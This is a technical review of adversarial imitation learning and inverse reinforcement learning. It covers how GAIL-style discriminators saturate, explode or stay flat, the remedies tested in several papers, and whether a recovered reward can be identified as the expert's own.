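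### Whether training can rest at an exact match

*C-GAIL* (Luo, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) proves that, when λ is positive, the same effect keeps training from staying at the desired state, where the policy equals the expert's and D is one half. The paper describes GAIL with differential equations for how the policy and the discriminator change over time. At the desired state, the discriminator would not change, but the entropy bonus would still push the policy away. The paper concludes that GAIL can't converge to the expert's policy even with unlimited data and network capacity. It also proves that the push disappears when λ is zero.

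The analysis assumes that updates are continuous and that the policy and the discriminator can change freely at every state and action. In its formula, the push depends on how random the expert's choices are in the states each action leads to. The formula averages over the first action, so it misses the effect of that action's own probability. In the two-room example, where no choices remain after the first, it would give no push, although the derivation above shows that there is one. The conclusion still holds, but the published proof doesn't cover this case.

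The theorem rules out convergence to one exact point, but it allows convergence to a point very close by. With λ at 0.001, the two-room game has a resting point 0.04 percentage points from the expert's policy. The entropy bonus therefore can't by itself explain why GAIL's scores often swing widely during training.

Luo and colleagues borrow a remedy from control theory, the study of how to steer a changing system towards a target. One part of their controller pulls D towards one half with strength k, and the other cancels the remaining push on the policy. They prove that training then converges to the desired state if it starts close enough, but only for a simplified version of GAIL that looks one step ahead. The simplified policy equation also leaves out the requirement that action probabilities sum to 1. Without it, a constant reward of 0.693 raises the probability of every action, so the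 controller has to cancel a push that wouldn't exist if the requirement were enforced.

The second part of the controller uses the expert's action probabilities, which are what the learner is trying to find. The practical algorithm therefore keeps only the first part, as a penalty of (k/2)(D − ½)² in the discriminator's training objective. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this version has no convergence guarantee. It also does not solve the problem shown by the theorem, which is that the policy, unlike the discriminator, was not at rest in the desired state.

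The penalty helped anyway. The table gives average returns and standard deviations for GAIL with and without it.

| Task | GAIL | GAIL with penalty | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,087 ± 187 | 2,411 ± 21 | 2,408 ± 110 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,293 ± 239 | 3,435 ± 50 | 3,465 ± 162 |
| Hopper | 2,579 ± 85 | 2,636 ± 8 | 2,631 ± 19 |
| Swimmer | 295 ± 3 | 298 ± 0 | 298 ± 1 |
| Walker2d | 2,589 ± 121 | 2,633 ± 12 | 2,631 ± 112 |

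The gains in average return were modest except on Ant, but returns varied much less. With a stronger baseline and four demonstrations, the penalty cut the training needed to reach 95% of the best return on Hopper from 0.51 million steps to 0.06 million, but made almost no difference on Walker2d. At the end of training, the distance between the learner's and the expert's state distributions was less than half as large with the penalty on all five tasks. On five Atari games, the penalty raised the average score in four and slightly lowered it in Seaquest.

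Adding the penalty to DiffAIL, an adversarial method that uses a diffusion model, lowered its score on Ant from 5,143 to 4,207. The expert's score was 4,228, so the version with the penalty imitated the expert more closely.

These results are evidence on whether flatness is a failure, because the penalty makes the discriminator flatter throughout training. For the two-room learner that goes left half the time, a penalty with k at 10 changes the best D from 0.615 to 0.533 for left, and from 0.286 to 0.438 for right. Left still scores higher than right, but by less. A flatter discriminator can evidently train a learner better, as long as it still ranks the actions correctly.

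### Where neither of them goes

The theory doesn't show that D ends at 0.5 for all states and actions. The best discriminator is ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π), which is zero divided by zero at any state-action pair that neither the expert nor the learner visits. Such a pair never appears in the loss, so every value of D there is equally good. The network's output there depends on its initial weights, what it learned from earlier versions of the policy, and how it extrapolates from the states it was trained on. Arenz and Neumann argue that these regions make the density ratio particularly hard to estimate, especially when states have many dimensions.

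Suppose the two-room building has a third door that the expert never uses. Early in training the learner tries it, the discriminator correctly gives it a low D, and the learner stops going there. After that, D stays low for this door only because of weights learned earlier, and later updates may shift it. If it drifts to 0.6, the reward for the third door is 0.916, while the reward for each of the other two is 0.693. The trained learner may never receive this higher reward because it no longer tries that door. A new policy with random initial behaviour would try it a third of the time, get the highest reward there, and learn to use it every time.

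A policy trained from scratch needs the most guidance in such places, because it begins by doing things that neither the expert nor a competent learner would do. The ant with two disabled legs is in a similar position. So the final discriminator may give the new policy no guidance in familiar states and bad guidance elsewhere.

### When a constant reward changes behaviour

A reward that is the same everywhere has no effect if every episode has the same length. But many tasks end early when the robot falls or reaches a goal, and most implementations implicitly give a reward of zero from then on, so the sign of the constant matters. With D at one half, −log(1 − D) gives the agent a reward of 0.693 for every step it survives, while log D gives it a penalty of 0.693 per step.

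In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) replaced GAIL's discriminator on Hopper with a fixed one that output 0.5 for every input, and trained a policy on −log(1 − D). Without using any demonstrations, the policy reached a return of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's, and outperformed behavioural cloning. The result supports Gleave and Toyer's warning about good scores on Hopper.

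In other tasks the same bonus is harmful. Kostrikov and colleagues consider an expert who goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, where the episode ends. A learner goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. Ignoring discounting, half of the learner's moves, like half of the expert's, go from 1 to 2, so the best D for that move is 0.5. A quarter of the learner's moves go from 2 to the goal, compared with half of the expert's, so the best D there is 2/3. The rewards for these two moves are 0.693 and 1.099, and the move from 2 back to 1 has a reward of approximately zero. With γ at 0.99, the direct route returns 1.78 and the detour 2.44, so the learner gets a higher return by taking the detour.

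The problem remains when the learner matches the expert. D is then 0.5 on both of the expert's moves, and the direct route returns 1.38. Neither ever moves back from 2 to 1, so D could take any value for that move, but the reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative. Even if the move back earns nothing, one detour raises the return to 2.04, and circling forever raises it to about 35. The exact match is therefore not an equilibrium, even with λ at zero. This happens because the reward is cut off when an episode finishes, and it doesn't contradict the derivation of GAIL, which assumes tasks that never end.

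Kostrikov and colleagues solve this by adding an absorbing state, which the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves. An extra input marks this state, so the discriminator can learn a reward for having finished, just as it does for any other state. At an exact match D is one half there too, so the agent earns 0.693 per step both before and after reaching the goal. The expert's route is now worth 69.3 in total, and finishing sooner no longer reduces the total. Letting the reinforcement learning algorithm learn the absorbing state's value was much more stable than computing it with a formula.

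Discriminator-Actor-Critic tested the fix on a simulated robot arm that had to touch a block as quickly as possible or push one block next to another. People provided the demonstrations by controlling the arm in virtual reality. With −log(1 − D) and no special treatment of endings, the learner failed completely despite 600 demonstrations, while the corrected method quickly learned to imitate them. The method also reuses old experience when training both networks, which cut the practice it needed by a factor of 10 on average.

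AIRL's reward, the logit, is zero at one half, so it avoids the bias there but not early in training. An untrained policy is easy to recognise, so most of its logits are negative, and the learner can lose less reward by ending the episode. Wang and Li (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, compared eight reward formulas on six tasks. The table shows the results for three of them with five demonstrations, on a scale where the expert scores about 1.

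| Reward | Ant | BipedalWalker | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Reacher | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 1.101 | 0.966 | 1.101 | 1.007 | 0.913 | 1.069 |
| log D | 0.014 | 0.020 | 1.104 | −0.004 | 0.887 | −0.001 |
| Logit | 0.014 | 0.324 | 1.105 | −0.004 | 0.912 | −0.001 |

All three did well on HalfCheetah and Reacher, where episodes have a fixed length. On the other four tasks, a fall ends the episode, and only −log(1 − D) worked reliably. Wang and Li conclude that the harm from a survival bonus may be less widespread than people think, and present this as conflicting with Kostrikov and colleagues' work. The conflict is smaller than it seems, because the robot-arm tasks mainly rewarded finishing quickly and none of these six tasks does.

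The failure of the logit is more surprising, though it depended on the reinforcement learning algorithm. The logit did well on BipedalWalker when Wang and Li switched from PPO to TD3. Its failure may also partly explain why AIRL collapsed in Ni and colleagues' experiments on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant but did somewhat better on HalfCheetah.

### Flatness and explanation

GAIL does not explain the expert's aims, but this has little to do with the discriminator ending at one half. If training stopped early and left large differences in the logit, those differences would reflect the learner's remaining mistakes rather than the expert's aims. A flat discriminator also does no harm to a method that stores its reward elsewhere, as AIRL does in g and f-IRL does in a separate network.

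GAIL normally produces a policy, and after a builder swaps the corridors this policy goes left 80% of the time, just as a clone would. If the owner still has the demonstrations, they can run adversarial training again in the new layout, and the result will depend on the discriminator's input. Arenz and Neumann note that some methods match states and actions, others only states, and others pairs of successive states. If the input is only the room the learner reached, the new learner will go right 80% of the time, as a soft-optimal expert who cared about the rooms would. If the input is only the choice of left or right, the new learner will go left as before.

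The demonstrations and the choice of inputs together act as an objective, even though nobody has written down a reward. The objective is to reproduce certain frequencies, which is less informative than a ranking of outcomes. If the builder locks room X and opens two new rooms, there are no recorded frequencies for either, so matching gives the learner no reason to prefer one to the other. A reward based on what the expert liked about X, such as its size or light, could rank them.

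## How a discriminator loses its signal during training

A discriminator normally outputs one half everywhere once the learner has matched the expert. But the reward can stop guiding the learner while its behaviour is still poor. The cause may be the discriminator, the formula that turns its output into a reward, or the way the policy learns from that reward. The discriminator's loss isn't enough to identify the cause, because the learner can lack guidance whether the loss is near zero or near chance level.

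### When the expert and the learner barely overlap

Early in training, the learner may do nothing that the expert does. At any state-action pair that only the learner visits, the best discriminator outputs zero, so the reward −log(1 − D) is also zero. If the learner visits only such pairs, a nearly correct attempt gets the same reward as a hopeless one. Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, explain this problem using a 2017 analysis of GANs by Arjovsky and Bottou. When two distributions don't overlap, the best discriminator classifies every sample correctly and its gradient is zero almost everywhere, a condition engineers call saturation.

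A slight overlap between the expert's and learner's distributions hardly helps. For example, a robot might have to stand on a mark. The expert's positions are normally distributed around the mark with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the learner's are centred 6 metres away with the same spread. At x metres from the mark towards the learner's centre, the best discriminator's logit is 18 − 6x. This is −18 at 6 metres and −12 at 5 metres, so the discriminator correctly scores the closer position higher. But the reward −log(1 − D) rises only from 0.00000002 to 0.000006, and a real network's errors would easily hide the difference. Using the logit itself as the reward, as AIRL does, would preserve a difference of 6 between the two positions, provided the network's logit is accurate so far from the expert's data.

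One remedy is to add random noise to every sample before the discriminator sees it. In this example, noise with a variance of 8 changes the logit to 2 − 0.67x, and the reward becomes 0.127 at 6 metres and 0.234 at 5 metres, which gives the learner a usable signal to move closer. But if the learner had started 60 metres away, the same noise would leave it with a logit of −200. The right amount of noise depends on the distance between the two sources, which changes throughout training.

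### A budget of information

Peng and colleagues adjust the noise automatically with an information bottleneck. An encoder network converts each sample x into a random code z, drawn from a normal distribution whose mean and variance depend on x. The discriminator sees only the code. Training limits the mutual information between x and z, which measures how much the code reveals about the sample. This quantity is hard to compute, so they limit an upper bound on it instead, where E(z|x) is the encoder's distribution over codes:

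average of KL( E(z|x), standard normal ) ≤ I_c

The discriminator's loss includes a penalty of β × (average KL − I_c). After each update, β rises if the codes carry more information about the sample than the limit I_c, and falls if they carry less. The noise therefore acts on a compressed version of the sample, and the encoder can't cancel it by spreading the codes out without exceeding the limit.

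A discriminator needs one bit of information per sample to separate two equally common sources perfectly, so a limit below one bit prevents perfect separation. Peng and colleagues set the limit at 0.5 for imitation. If the unit is bits, Fano's inequality, which relates information to error rates, caps accuracy on the noisy codes at about 89%. If the unit is nats (one bit is 0.693 nats), the cap is about 95%.

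They tested the method on a simulated humanoid that had to reproduce motion-capture clips. Each adversarial learner received a single clip, or about 100 samples. The table shows the average error in joint rotation, in radians.

| Method | Backflip | Cartwheel | Dance | Run | Spinkick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.01 | 2.88 | 2.93 | 2.63 | 2.88 |
| GAIL | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
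| GAIL with noise on inputs | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| GAIL with gradient penalty | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| GAIL with bottleneck | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| GAIL with both | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Hand-designed reward | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The bottleneck cut GAIL's error by about half or more on every acrobatic skill, but made little difference on the run because running was easy. Plain noise was unreliable and made GAIL slightly worse on the cartwheel and the run. Behavioural cloning failed despite having 10,000 samples from policies trained on the hand-designed reward. With both the bottleneck and a gradient penalty, the learner outperformed those policies on the dance and the run.

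Adjusting β during training also mattered. With a small fixed β, the learner did no better than GAIL, and with a large one it improved quickly at first but ended up worse. In a harder test, which involved imitating running from video frames of 64 by 64 pixels, only the version with the bottleneck learned to run.

Peng and colleagues also added the bottleneck to AIRL, learned rewards in two mazes, and used them to train new policies in mirror images of the mazes. In the harder maze, policies trained on AIRL's reward had an average return of −0.2. Adding the bottleneck raised this to 74.0, and adding a gradient penalty as well raised it to 156.5, compared with 153.2 for the expert. But random codes with no limit on information gave 62.3, and the standard deviations with and without the limit were both above 30, so the limit may have contributed little. In the simpler maze, a gradient penalty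 alone did as well as the penalty and the bottleneck together.

### Keeping the discriminator smooth

A gradient penalty is an extra term in the discriminator's loss that grows when the output changes too steeply between nearby inputs. The aim is to make the output Lipschitz-continuous, meaning the difference between any two outputs is at most a constant K times the distance between their inputs. In the example of the robot and the mark, a K of 1 per metre means the logits at 0 and 6 metres can differ by at most 6. The discriminator's output therefore has to slope gradually from "expert" to "learner" across the gap, and this slope leads the robot towards the mark.

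In *Lipschitzness is all you need to tame off-policy generative adversarial imitation learning*, Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2022) argue that this smoothness is essential. Off-policy methods reuse old experience, so they depend heavily on a network that estimates the value of each action. Blondé and colleagues prove that if nothing limits how sharply the reward varies, variations in these values can compound over successive steps and explode. In their experiments, an unconstrained discriminator gave the worst results of all the options. They conclude that the method learns nothing without the constraint, at least on affordable hardware.

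The largest study of these choices, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021), found that explicit regularisation is not always necessary. The study trained more than 500,000 agents on ten control tasks while varying over 50 design choices. On the four easiest tasks (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant), agents got excellent results with no explicit regulariser. Regularisation mattered on the humanoid and on tasks where a five-fingered hand had to open a door, hammer a nail or turn a pen.

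Spectral normalisation worked best overall. It rescales each layer's weights so that the layer can't magnify differences between its inputs. The gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay came close behind. Dropout and weight decay are standard techniques from supervised learning. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and weight decay keeps the weights small. Their success surprised Orsini and colleagues, who had not seen anyone use either in adversarial imitation.

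Blondé and colleagues reply that both techniques also make the network smoother, though less directly. They cite a result that dropout at rate r multiplies a layer's Lipschitz constant by 1 − r. Orsini and colleagues found that 75% dropout worked best in the hidden layers, which by this result would reduce each layer's constant to a quarter of its original value.

This reply doesn't cover the runs without any regulariser. But in those runs the best learning rate for the discriminator was 0.000001, over a hundred times lower than the best rate for the policy, and Orsini and colleagues suspect that learning this slowly also acts as a regulariser. Both studies therefore support the view that something has to stop the discriminator from separating the sources too sharply, but they differ on whether it has to be an explicit smoothness constraint. C-GAIL achieves a similar effect by penalising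 discriminator outputs that move away from one half.

### Cues that have nothing to do with the task

A discriminator can also saturate when the learner's actions are nearly right, because it can use any difference between the recordings to lower its loss. Suppose cameras recorded the two-room expert by day, and the learner practises at night. The discriminator can then classify every image by brightness. It outputs a value near zero whether the learner goes left or right, so the reward doesn't indicate which door to take.

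An information budget wouldn't necessarily solve this. If the budget limits accuracy to 89%, the discriminator can use all of it on brightness and output about 0.11 for both doors. The reward is then no longer close to zero, but it is still the same for both doors. Peng and colleagues expect a bottleneck to make the network ignore irrelevant cues, and their video experiment gives some support. The discriminator with the bottleneck was most sensitive to coherent patches around the running figure, whereas GAIL's sensitivity was less structured. That makes sense if the figure's movement was the most informative difference between the videos. The designer still has to make sure that the most informative cue is a relevant one, because a bottleneck only limits how much information the discriminator can use.

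Human demonstrations contain many such cues. In the door and hammer tasks that Orsini and colleagues used, people could pause to think and end the recording when they judged they had finished. The learner always had to act for exactly 200 steps, and some human recordings were longer. Even a learner that opened the door perfectly may therefore have been unable to match the demonstrations exactly.

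Letting the discriminator see actions as well as states usually helped when the demonstrations came from a trained program, but it did harm when they came from humans, possibly because the learner had to make similar movements at a different speed. Smaller discriminators and stronger regularisation helped more with the human data, which suggests that the discriminator was overfitting to people's habits.

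The best reward formula also changed, from the logit with synthetic demonstrations to −log(1 − D) with human ones. With an ideal discriminator, −log(1 − D) corresponds to minimising the Jensen-Shannon divergence, in which the penalty for any one mismatch is finite. The logit corresponds to a divergence that becomes infinite if the learner visits a single state that the expert never visits. Orsini and colleagues think that a finite penalty may suit demonstrations that the learner can't fully match. They had human data for only two tasks, so this explanation is tentative, but the change in results is a good reason not to choose a method only from tests on synthetic experts.

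The simplest remedy is to withhold the cue, for instance by removing actions from the discriminator's input. Another is to alter the recordings in ways that suit the task, which Blondé and colleagues list among the ways to weaken a discriminator. For example, randomly changing the brightness of every image would make day and night harder to tell apart. Both remedies require the designer to know which cue is irrelevant, just as someone in the cloning example had to know that the dashboard light was an effect of braking.

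### When the reward becomes too large

The reward −log(1 − D) has no upper limit. It is 4.6 when D is 0.99 and 13.8 when D is 0.999999. *Exploring Gradient Explosion in Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) connects this to the difference between stochastic and deterministic policies. A stochastic policy spreads its probability over a range of actions, while a deterministic one always chooses the same action in a given state. Many researchers prefer deterministic policies because these policies learn from much less practice.

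We can treat a deterministic policy as a very narrow normal distribution. Suppose the expert's steering angle in some state has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the learner's average angle is 0.1 away from the expert's. If the learner's standard deviation is also 0.1, the best discriminator outputs 0.62 at the expert's average angle, and the reward there is 0.97. If the learner's standard deviation is 0.01, it almost never chooses that angle, so the best discriminator's output is close enough to 1 to make the reward about 48. A deterministic learner still adds random exploration to its actions during training, so it can encounter a reward this large, which can ruin its estimates for everything else.

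Wang and colleagues trained three deterministic and two stochastic versions of GAIL on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, repeating each experiment 11 times. All the stochastic runs converged, but they were about ten times slower. The deterministic versions sometimes failed early and never recovered, with an average failure rate of over 36%. On Walker2d, gradients exploded in 4 of the 11 runs of SD3, a deterministic method.

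They also present a theorem that the policy's gradient grows without limit as the policy becomes deterministic, whenever the learner's action differs from the expert's. The published proof is not convincing because it relies on a factor that grows as the policy narrows, but the formula multiplies that factor by the learner's probability density at the expert's action, which shrinks far faster. For a fixed gap between the two actions, the product goes to zero. The experiments and the size of the reward itself are better evidence for the claim.

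Even the experiments leave some doubt about why the runs failed. Wang and colleagues report that D came very close to 1 in the failed runs, but they describe this value once as the output for the expert's samples and once as the output for the learner's. If it is the output for the expert's samples, a saturated discriminator would also produce a value close to 1.

Their remedy, CREDO, clips the reward so that it never exceeds 5. Clipping greatly reduced the number of failed SD3 runs, and the method still needed only about a tenth as much practice as a stochastic version. They also argue that the logit is safer than −log(1 − D) because it reaches any given limit at a higher D. The difference is real but tiny, since the logit reaches 5 at a D of 0.99331 and −log(1 − D) reaches it at 0.99326.

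Orsini and colleagues had found that clipping gave only small gains with −log(1 − D) and none with log D or the logit, although it helped FAIRL's exponential reward a lot. The two findings are compatible because Orsini and colleagues' scores estimate the best result from about 13 random configurations, so a setting that occasionally collapses would barely affect them. Someone who can do only one run has more reason to clip the reward.

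### When the policy doesn't use the signal

In Sohm and colleagues' Klask experiment, the discriminator's score fell as the distance from peg to ball grew, with a rank correlation of −1, but its output stayed within 0.02 of one half. The signal neither saturated nor exploded, yet the learner played poorly.

With GAIL's usual reward, staying close to the ball would earn about 0.74 per step instead of 0.69. Reinforcement learning algorithms often rescale rewards, which can compensate for such a small difference, but rescaling also amplifies the errors in the discriminator's output. The signal therefore helps only if those errors are smaller than the difference itself. The constant part of the reward, which favours long episodes, doesn't explain the poor play, because GAIL's episodes averaged 104 steps, compared with 147 for the clone.

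Because the learner could move faster than the expert, Sohm and colleagues treat the result only as a measure of what the discriminator responds to. They don't claim that the narrow range of the discriminator's output caused the failure or that GAIL has a fundamental limit here. Giving the learner the expert's speed limit would be a natural next test.

They also suggest using such a discriminator to discover useful features. The expert's training reward included a term for closeness to the ball, and the discriminator picked up this feature without access to that reward. This could help an engineer design a reward by hand, but the score compares the expert with one particular learner, so it would not reveal a feature on which that learner already matched the expert.

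Cloning showed a similar gap between training measures and play. Sohm and colleagues trained clones on 80,000, 250,000, 1 million and 5 million steps from the program that served as the expert, with five repetitions at each size. The share of variation in the expert's actions that the clone could predict rose from 44% to 67%. But the clones' goal difference stayed about 0.015 goals per episode below the expert's.

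They attribute this to errors that compound once the clone leaves familiar states. On a physical table, the clone trained on 5 million steps engaged the ball 31% less often than the expert and was slower to return to it after losing contact, which fits that explanation. Limited capacity may also have contributed, because the network had only two layers of 64 units and they did not test other architectures.

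A robot experiment in *TAD* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows that a policy can also fail to use a discriminator that is good enough. The learner was a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It had to pick up an object and place it on a plate. It initially succeeded 26.2% of the time, while its teacher, a better-trained network of the same type, succeeded 93.8% of the time. The discriminator compared the learner with a fixed set of the teacher's runs. The table shows successive attempts.

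| Discriminator | Its accuracy | Policy learning rate | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees states and actions, 100 updates per round | Near 99.8% | At most 0.00001 | 25.4% |
| Fewer updates and softened labels | 70–80% | At most 0.00001 | About 26% |
| Sees joint positions only, more regularisation | About 78% | 0.000002 | 26.2% |
| Same as previous row | – | 0.00005 | 68.8% |
| Same, with four passes over each batch later in training | – | 0.00005 | 76.6% |

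The policy's small updates were probably the main obstacle in the first row, although the result looks like typical saturation. Reducing the discriminator's accuracy didn't help, but results improved greatly when Zhu and Wang kept the discriminator's recipe and raised the policy's learning rate 25-fold. A separate method, in which the teacher scored the learner's actions directly, also reached only 28.1% at the lowest learning rate.

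The comparison isn't controlled, because several settings changed between attempts and Zhu and Wang did not repeat the training runs. They also never tried the most accurate discriminator at the higher learning rate, so that discriminator could have been a second obstacle. Adding a gradient penalty to the working version barely changed the share of episodes in which the robot succeeded at some point (69.1%), but the share that ended in success fell from 46.5% to 41.0%.

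In another test, they replaced the discriminator's reward with random noise, and the success rate during training still peaked at 42%. That peak came from noisy training runs, not a proper evaluation, but someone who saw only the training curve might have concluded that the discriminator was working.

### Newer discriminators and reward formulas

Since the 2021 study, researchers have also tried changing the kind of network that does the classifying. Lai, Wang and colleagues, in *Diffusion-Reward Adversarial Imitation Learning*, build the discriminator from a diffusion model, which learns to predict the noise in a corrupted sample. The method, DRAIL, adds noise to a state-action pair and asks the network to predict that noise under two labels, "expert" and "learner". The label that fits the pair better should give the smaller error. If L₊ is the error under "expert" and L₋ the error under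 "learner", then

D = 1 / (1 + exp(L₊ − L₋))

With errors of 0.3 and 1.1, for example, the logit, which is the learner's reward, is 0.8 and D is 0.69. Because the network trains on noisy copies of each pair, it also learns about the region around that pair, which probably makes its output smoother. In a simple test where the expert's actions followed a broken sine wave, GAIL's discriminator gave high values only in a narrow band around the demonstrations, while DRAIL's output fell gradually with distance and so could still guide a learner that was some way off.

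Lai and colleagues compared DRAIL with several other methods on six simulated tasks, and it was best or close to best on each. In one task, a robot arm had to push a block to a target. When they doubled the random variation in the starting positions and targets, DRAIL still succeeded more than 95% of the time, compared with 79% for the best alternative, a diffusion policy trained by cloning. With a tenth of the demonstrations, DRAIL succeeded over 80% of the time, while the other adversarial methods fell below 50%. A smoother reward should help most in such conditions, where the learner often strays from the recorded states.

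Chirra and colleagues leave the discriminator alone and change the formula that converts its logit x into a reward. They used a language model to search for a better one. The search began with the four standard formulas, and the model repeatedly combined pairs of candidates into new ones, written as short pieces of code. Chirra and colleagues trained a policy with each candidate on a simplified version of Space Invaders, and kept the formulas whose policies ended up closest to the expert's behaviour. After about 200 candidates and three hours, the best was

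r(x) = 0.5 × sigmoid(x) × (tanh(x) + 1)

The table compares this formula, which they call DAIL, with GAIL's.

| Logit | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL reward | 0.127 | 0.313 | 0.693 | 1.313 | 2.127 |
| DAIL reward | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.250 | 0.644 | 0.865 |

During training, most of the learner's logits were between −1 and 0, with a tail reaching about −2 that Chirra and colleagues associate with nearly random behaviour. GAIL's reward at −2 is still 18% of its reward at zero, while DAIL's is less than 1%, so DAIL separates mediocre from random behaviour more clearly. DAIL's reward also never exceeds 1, so it can't grow without limit as D approaches 1.

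On Space Invaders, DAIL's policy ended up 20% closer to the expert than GAIL's and scored 12.5% higher. The formula also did well on other games and on simulated robots that were not used in the search. Some of DAIL's advantage over AIRL in the games may arise because its reward is always positive, so the learner never has a reason to end an episode early.

DAIL also depends on how the designer regularises the discriminator. Averaged over three games, on a scale where the expert scores 1, the results were:

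| Regulariser | DAIL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Weight decay | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.80 | 0.32 |

DAIL won with the three regularisers that make the network smoother and lost in the other two cases. This fits its reward formula, which is almost completely flat at very negative logits. At a logit of −10, DAIL's reward is roughly a ten-trillionth, compared with 0.00005 for GAIL, so a saturated discriminator gives a DAIL learner even less guidance. The formula seems to work well when something else has already kept the discriminator informative.

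With language models, separation is a problem from the start, because two models' answers can differ in phrasing, layout and length as well as in quality. Zhu and Wang describe GAD, a method that trains a discriminator on text from a teacher model and a student model. Before the adversarial stage, the student learns from the teacher's outputs by supervised fine-tuning, and the discriminator has its own warm-up. Fine-tuning makes the student's answers more like the teacher's, so the discriminator has fewer easy cues and the two sources are more likely to overlap. This may also partly explain why it helped Wiliński and colleagues to fine-tune first.

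ROPD, another method that Zhu and Wang describe, replaces the discriminator with a rubric. It compares the teacher's and student's answers to each prompt, derives criteria from the differences and scores the student's answers against those criteria. A rubric can still include an irrelevant criterion, such as a preference for longer answers, but a person can find it by reading the rubric.

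## Whether the recovered reward is the expert's own

Even if training goes well and the method returns a reward whose soft-optimal policy reproduces the expert's behaviour exactly, the expert may have been pursuing a different reward, because many others would reproduce that behaviour just as well. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) connects this problem to a 1976 warning by the economist Robert Lucas. Lucas argued that a change in government policy also changes the decision rules people follow, so a model of their old rules will mispredict them. Predicting behaviour in a changed environment requires the specific reward people face, and a reward that only fits the observed behaviour may not be enough.

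### One behaviour, many rewards

Reward shaping, the addition of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), produces many of these alternatives. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that it preserves the optimal policy under any dynamics, because it lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount:

Q_shaped(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

The best action therefore stays the best. A soft-optimal agent's behaviour doesn't change either, because its odds of choosing one action over another depend only on the difference between their values in the same state.

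The two-room example shows how much this allows. Let γ and the temperature both be 1, and let each room have a final step in which the agent can only stop. The first row of the table gives a reward for an expert who wants room X. The other two rows give shaped versions of that reward, with Φ equal to zero at the start and after the episode ends.

| Reward | Turn left | Turn right | Stop in X | Stop in Y | Goes left now | Goes left after the corridors swap |
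|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 1.386 | 0 | 80% | 20% |
| Φ is 1.386 in X and 0 in Y | 1.386 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| Φ is −3 in X and 2 in Y | −3 | 2 | 4.386 | −2 | 80% | 0.001% |

The second row describes someone who likes turning left and doesn't care about rooms. The third describes someone who hates turning left but puts up with it for a large reward in X. An observer couldn't tell these three people apart from recordings made in the original building, however many there were. They behave very differently after the swap because the rewards for turning stay attached to the turns, as in Fu and colleagues' three-state example.

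Cao and colleagues work out exactly how many rewards fit. Take any function v of the state. There is exactly one reward for which the observed policy is soft-optimal and v is the value function:

r(s,a) = T log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

The policy places no restriction on v. In a problem with 16 states and 4 actions, there are 64 rewards to find. The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 48 independent numbers. That leaves 16 free, one for each state. Setting v to zero everywhere gives T log π, which is the behavioural clone rewritten as a reward. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this the "trivial estimator". It fits the behaviour perfectly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that a method has found what the expert wants.

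For a soft-optimal expert, shaping is the only ambiguity of this kind. Kang traces the result to a 2002 paper by the econometricians Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to continuous states and actions, and adds that the reward can take any value at state-action pairs the expert reaches with probability zero.

A strictly optimal expert reveals even less. If the two-room expert always went left, any positive preference for left would fit its behaviour. The expert occasionally goes right, and the frequency shows how strong its preference is, provided the temperature is known.

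### What a second environment adds

Cao and colleagues prove that observing the same reward at work in two sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors, can identify it up to a constant. To see why, call the payments for the two turns L and R, and the payments for the two rooms X and Y. The original recordings show that

(L + X) − (R + Y) = 1.386

After the builder swaps the corridors, the expert's log odds of going left equal (L + Y) − (R + X). If the expert now goes left 20% of the time, the log odds are −1.386, and the two equations give L = R and X − Y = 1.386, so the expert cares only about the room. If the expert still goes left 80% of the time, it cares only about the turn. If the figure is 60%, the log odds are 0.405, so turning left is worth 0.896 more than turning right, and room X is worth 0.490 more than room Y.

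Changing the discount factor works in a similar way, because the expert gets any reward for turning one step before any reward for the room. Suppose a second expert has the same reward function but a γ of 0.5. If only the room is rewarded, this expert's preference for going left is half as strong and the odds of going left fall from 4:1 to 2:1, but if only the turn is rewarded, the odds stay at 4:1.

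The environments have to differ in a way that helps identify the reward, so repainting the corridors would add nothing. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), identification fails whenever shaping the reward with one function in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same new reward. The two-room swap leaves one such ambiguity. Subtracting 1 from the reward for each room and adding 1 to the reward for each corridor leaves the total unchanged in both layouts, because every run uses one corridor and one room. The change would matter in a third layout that let the expert stay at the start.

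*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies two experts with the same reward in different environments. According to Rawat and Rust, it proves that a reward can transfer to new dynamics without being fully identified if the transition matrices of the observed environments are linearly independent. But this requires finding two experts with the same reward or being able to experiment on one, which Rawat and Rust call a luxury.

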